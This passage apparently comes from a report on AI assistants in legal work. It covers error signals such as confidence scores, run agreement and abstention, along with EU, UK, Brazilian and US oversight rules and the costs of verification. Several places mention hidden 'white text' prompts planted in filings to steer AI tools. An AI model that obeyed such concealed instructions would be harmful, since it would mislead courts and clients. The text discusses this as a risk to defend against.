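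The largest experiment with judges, *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to receive an AI assistant with training in its use, the assistant with only general training, or general training alone. At the median level of exposure to the assistant and its specific training, a district resolved 6.3% more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly. The experiment didn't measure whether judges caught errors, and appeals are a weak measure of missed ones because a party may never learn that the judge relied on a misread exhibit. However, the specific training led judges to ask fewer open-ended legal questions, whose answers take longer to verify, and to use the assistant more for tasks such as improving a text.

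### Confidence as a warning

A firm that can't check every answer needs to choose which ones a person should review. One option is to have the model score its confidence in each answer and review those with low scores.

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three systems on 60 Indian contract-law cases and found high-confidence error rates of 31.7%, 15.0% and 6.7%. These rates appear to be shares of all the cases, since they correspond to whole numbers (19, 9 and 4 of 60), so the share of confident answers that were wrong could be higher. The models did badly on recent changes in the law, including the 2018 amendments to India's Specific Relief Act. A model that has learned the old rule may state it with high confidence.

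The same problem could arise with damaged documents, which this test did not cover. A model may detect an error if "nine" has been changed to "none", but a change to "six" leaves no sign of error that would lower the model's confidence.

### Agreement between runs

Another option is to ask a model the same question several times and check the cases where its answers differ. Answers that agree can still be wrong, however.

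In the general-language tests of their study of multilingual law exams, Ioannou and colleagues ran the small model LLaMA 3.2-3B 30 times on 300 sentence pairs in each language. They measured how much more often it gave its most common answer than its second most common. This gap was widest in Thai, so by this measure the model was more consistent in Thai than in English, but its Thai answers were little better than guesses. The team had scored the majority answer from the 30 runs, so voting did not make the Thai answers accurate.

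The result comes from unaltered sentences and a small model from 2024, so it doesn't show how often current models are consistently wrong about legal documents.

Majority voting improves accuracy when errors are independent. If a model is right 80% of the time, the majority of five runs is right about 94% of the time when the runs err independently, but still only 80% when they all make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that majority votes among LLM judges added little because the judges' errors were not independent.

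Damaged input makes shared errors especially likely, because every run uses the same text. If the OCR software dropped a lease amendment that changed the notice period, five runs will probably all give the old period. A second answer based on the page images, or on text from a different OCR program, is a better check because it may not contain the same extraction error.

### When the model should decline to answer

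A model can also abstain by answering that the documents don't settle the question, which is often the right response when facts are missing. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) points out that an invented citation is more dangerous for a lawyer than a cautious non-answer, because the citation is plausible enough to act on.

Models have been poor at declining to answer when they should. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, summarise two general studies from 2025. Kirichenko and colleagues found that additional training in reasoning made abstention worse by an average of 24%, and that larger models were little better at it. Joren and colleagues found that leading commercial models often gave a wrong answer when they had too little information to answer correctly. Lou and Shin also report that models silently fill in missing facts 41.1% of the time,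 but that figure comes from a study of instructions that users had left out of a prompt, so it is weak evidence of how models handle missing facts in a case.

The newer evidence is more limited. *Who Makes the Decision?* (November 2026), a study of cryptocurrency monitoring, cites work showing that models answer largely regardless of whether the evidence determines the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested current models, including Claude Opus 5, on incomplete accounts of Chinese civil cases, but the task required a prediction. The low scores therefore show how much the missing facts mattered, not whether the models would have declined to answer if they could.

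Making models better at abstaining would help most when information is visibly missing, as when a page is illegible or a tenant never mentions a date. It would not help with the lease, because a lease without its amendment looks complete and appears to answer the question.

A firm can test any of these signals on answers that its lawyers have already checked. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the signal flags 200, including 60 of the wrong ones. Checking only the flagged answers would leave 40 errors among the other 800, an error rate of 5%. As in document review, the error rate can be much higher for bad scans than overall, so the firm should calculate the results for bad scans separately.

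### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has the most detailed requirements, but they apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. In the courts, these are systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts. Similar uses in alternative dispute resolution also count. This category does not cover purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, or a law firm's own contract-review software. The Act also exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, so whether a tool that summarises filings for a judge is high-risk may be open to argument.

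Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard it and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that this bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and the user's accountability, so awareness alone may not be enough.

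Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their surroundings, and, where appropriate, their security measures must address inputs designed to make a model fail. Other articles require providers to test high-risk systems and to tell users what levels of accuracy and robustness to expect. These provisions come closest to requiring a test on bad input, but none mentions scanned pages or hidden text, so a provider could choose a test that includes neither.

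These high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and *Prompt Injection Hacking* by Bush and Gray still gives August 2026. But in November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for uses of this kind to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Anyone relying on the original date should check the amended text.

### Judges in England, Wales and Brazil

The judiciary of England and Wales issued revised *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* in October 2025. It covers "white text", its term for hidden prompts and other concealed text, and treats it as a further reason for judges to take personal responsibility for anything produced in their name. It doesn't require anyone to test a tool on a document with white text.

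In Brazil, Resolution 615 of the National Council of Justice (CNJ), from March 2025, allows judges to use language models as an aid. Judges must review the output and remain fully responsible for their decisions. Courts must assess the impact of high-risk tools and monitor them, but the resolution doesn't appear to require tests on poor scans or hidden instructions. The CNJ's 2026 technical note on hidden text adds practical advice on preparing filings, but it is only guidance.

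### Lawyers and judges in the United States

American lawyers have a general duty of competence, which the American Bar Association (ABA) applied to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). Lawyers must have a reasonable understanding of a tool's capabilities and limits. How much they need to verify depends on the tool and the task, and they may verify less if earlier testing gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". Guidance in Texas, California, Michigan and North Carolina also tells lawyers to understand a tool's limits before using it for clients, according to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026).

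The opinion gives lawyers a reason to test a tool on bad input, though it doesn't require them to. Williams argues that results on clean text do not carry over to a 500-page scanned record. A firm that has tested a tool only on clean contracts would therefore have little basis for reducing its checks on scanned ones.

New York's court rule, which took effect on 1 June 2026, allows the use of AI and includes a model rule that individual judges may adopt. Where a judge adopts it, lawyers and people without lawyers must review AI-assisted filings carefully and make sure they contain no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. Signing a filing certifies that the review took place. The signature doesn't establish that the review was effective, and the person signing may not know how often the tool fails on that kind of document.

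Bush and Gray argue that a lawyer who uses AI without safeguards against hidden instructions could breach the duties of competence and supervision. They recommend comparing the visible page with the extracted text. This is legal advice from practitioners, and they cite no decision punishing a lawyer for being deceived this way.

The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) reports similar interim guidance for federal courts, which instructs judges and court staff to verify all AI output independently and holds them accountable for work done with it.

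| Rules | What the person must do | Test on damaged or manipulated input |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk court systems | Oversee the system and be able to disregard its output | General testing and robustness duties; no specific test of scans or hidden text |
| England and Wales, guidance to judges | Take personal responsibility | None, but judges are told about hidden text |
| Brazil, Resolution 615 | Review the output and remain fully responsible | No specific test; impact assessments for high-risk tools |
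| ABA Opinion 512 | Verify in proportion to the tool and task | None, but earlier testing can justify less checking |
| New York model rule | Review the filing and certify it | None |
| US federal courts, interim guidance | Verify all output | None reported |

Williams criticises this approach for replacing evidence with procedures. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a lawyer filed documents containing invented material even though the law firm's written policy required independent verification.

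### Does checking cancel the time saved?

If a lawyer has to check everything, using AI may save no time. The Decoder's *AI legal assistants are making mistakes in one out of six cases* reported this objection from a 2024 Stanford study of legal research tools. Williams, following earlier work, calls it the "verification-value paradox". The objection is strongest for omissions, because a lawyer who wants to be sure that a summary of a 300-page file leaves out nothing important has to read the whole file, which makes the summary unnecessary.

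For other tasks, checking an answer is much quicker than finding it. In the debt experiment, students with the assistant took about a quarter less time per requirement, including any checking they did. They saved around 30% on four requirements that meant searching several pages for a specific fact. On the chain of title, which required more reasoning about who had owned the debt, the saving was 18% and could have been due to chance. A lawyer can therefore use a model for the parts of a task that are easy to verify and do the rest by hand, which is one of the options Williams lists.

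The amount of checking can also depend on what an error would cost. Suppose a check takes a lawyer ten minutes at $300 an hour, which comes to $50, and catches 80% of errors. The check is worth its cost when the chance of an error × 0.8 × the cost of that error is more than $50.

| Chance that the answer is wrong | Check if an error would cost more than |
|---|---|
| 1% | $6,250 |
| 5% | $1,250 |
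| 20% | about $310 |

An error in a termination notice could cost months of rent, which would justify checking every row. A wrong date in an internal index might justify a check only if the source was a bad scan. This calculation leaves out harm to people who don't pay for the check, such as a defendant whose wages a creditor takes after a faulty judgment. A court should therefore set a lower threshold for checking than a firm that counts only its own losses.

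The calculation also requires an error rate, which the lawyer usually doesn't have. Williams argues that the statistical methods used in document review don't apply to generated documents, because each one is a single piece of writing. That objection is fair for a legal brief, but when a firm asks for the notice period in 5,000 leases, it can estimate the error rate from random samples of the answers, with a separate sample for the scanned leases.
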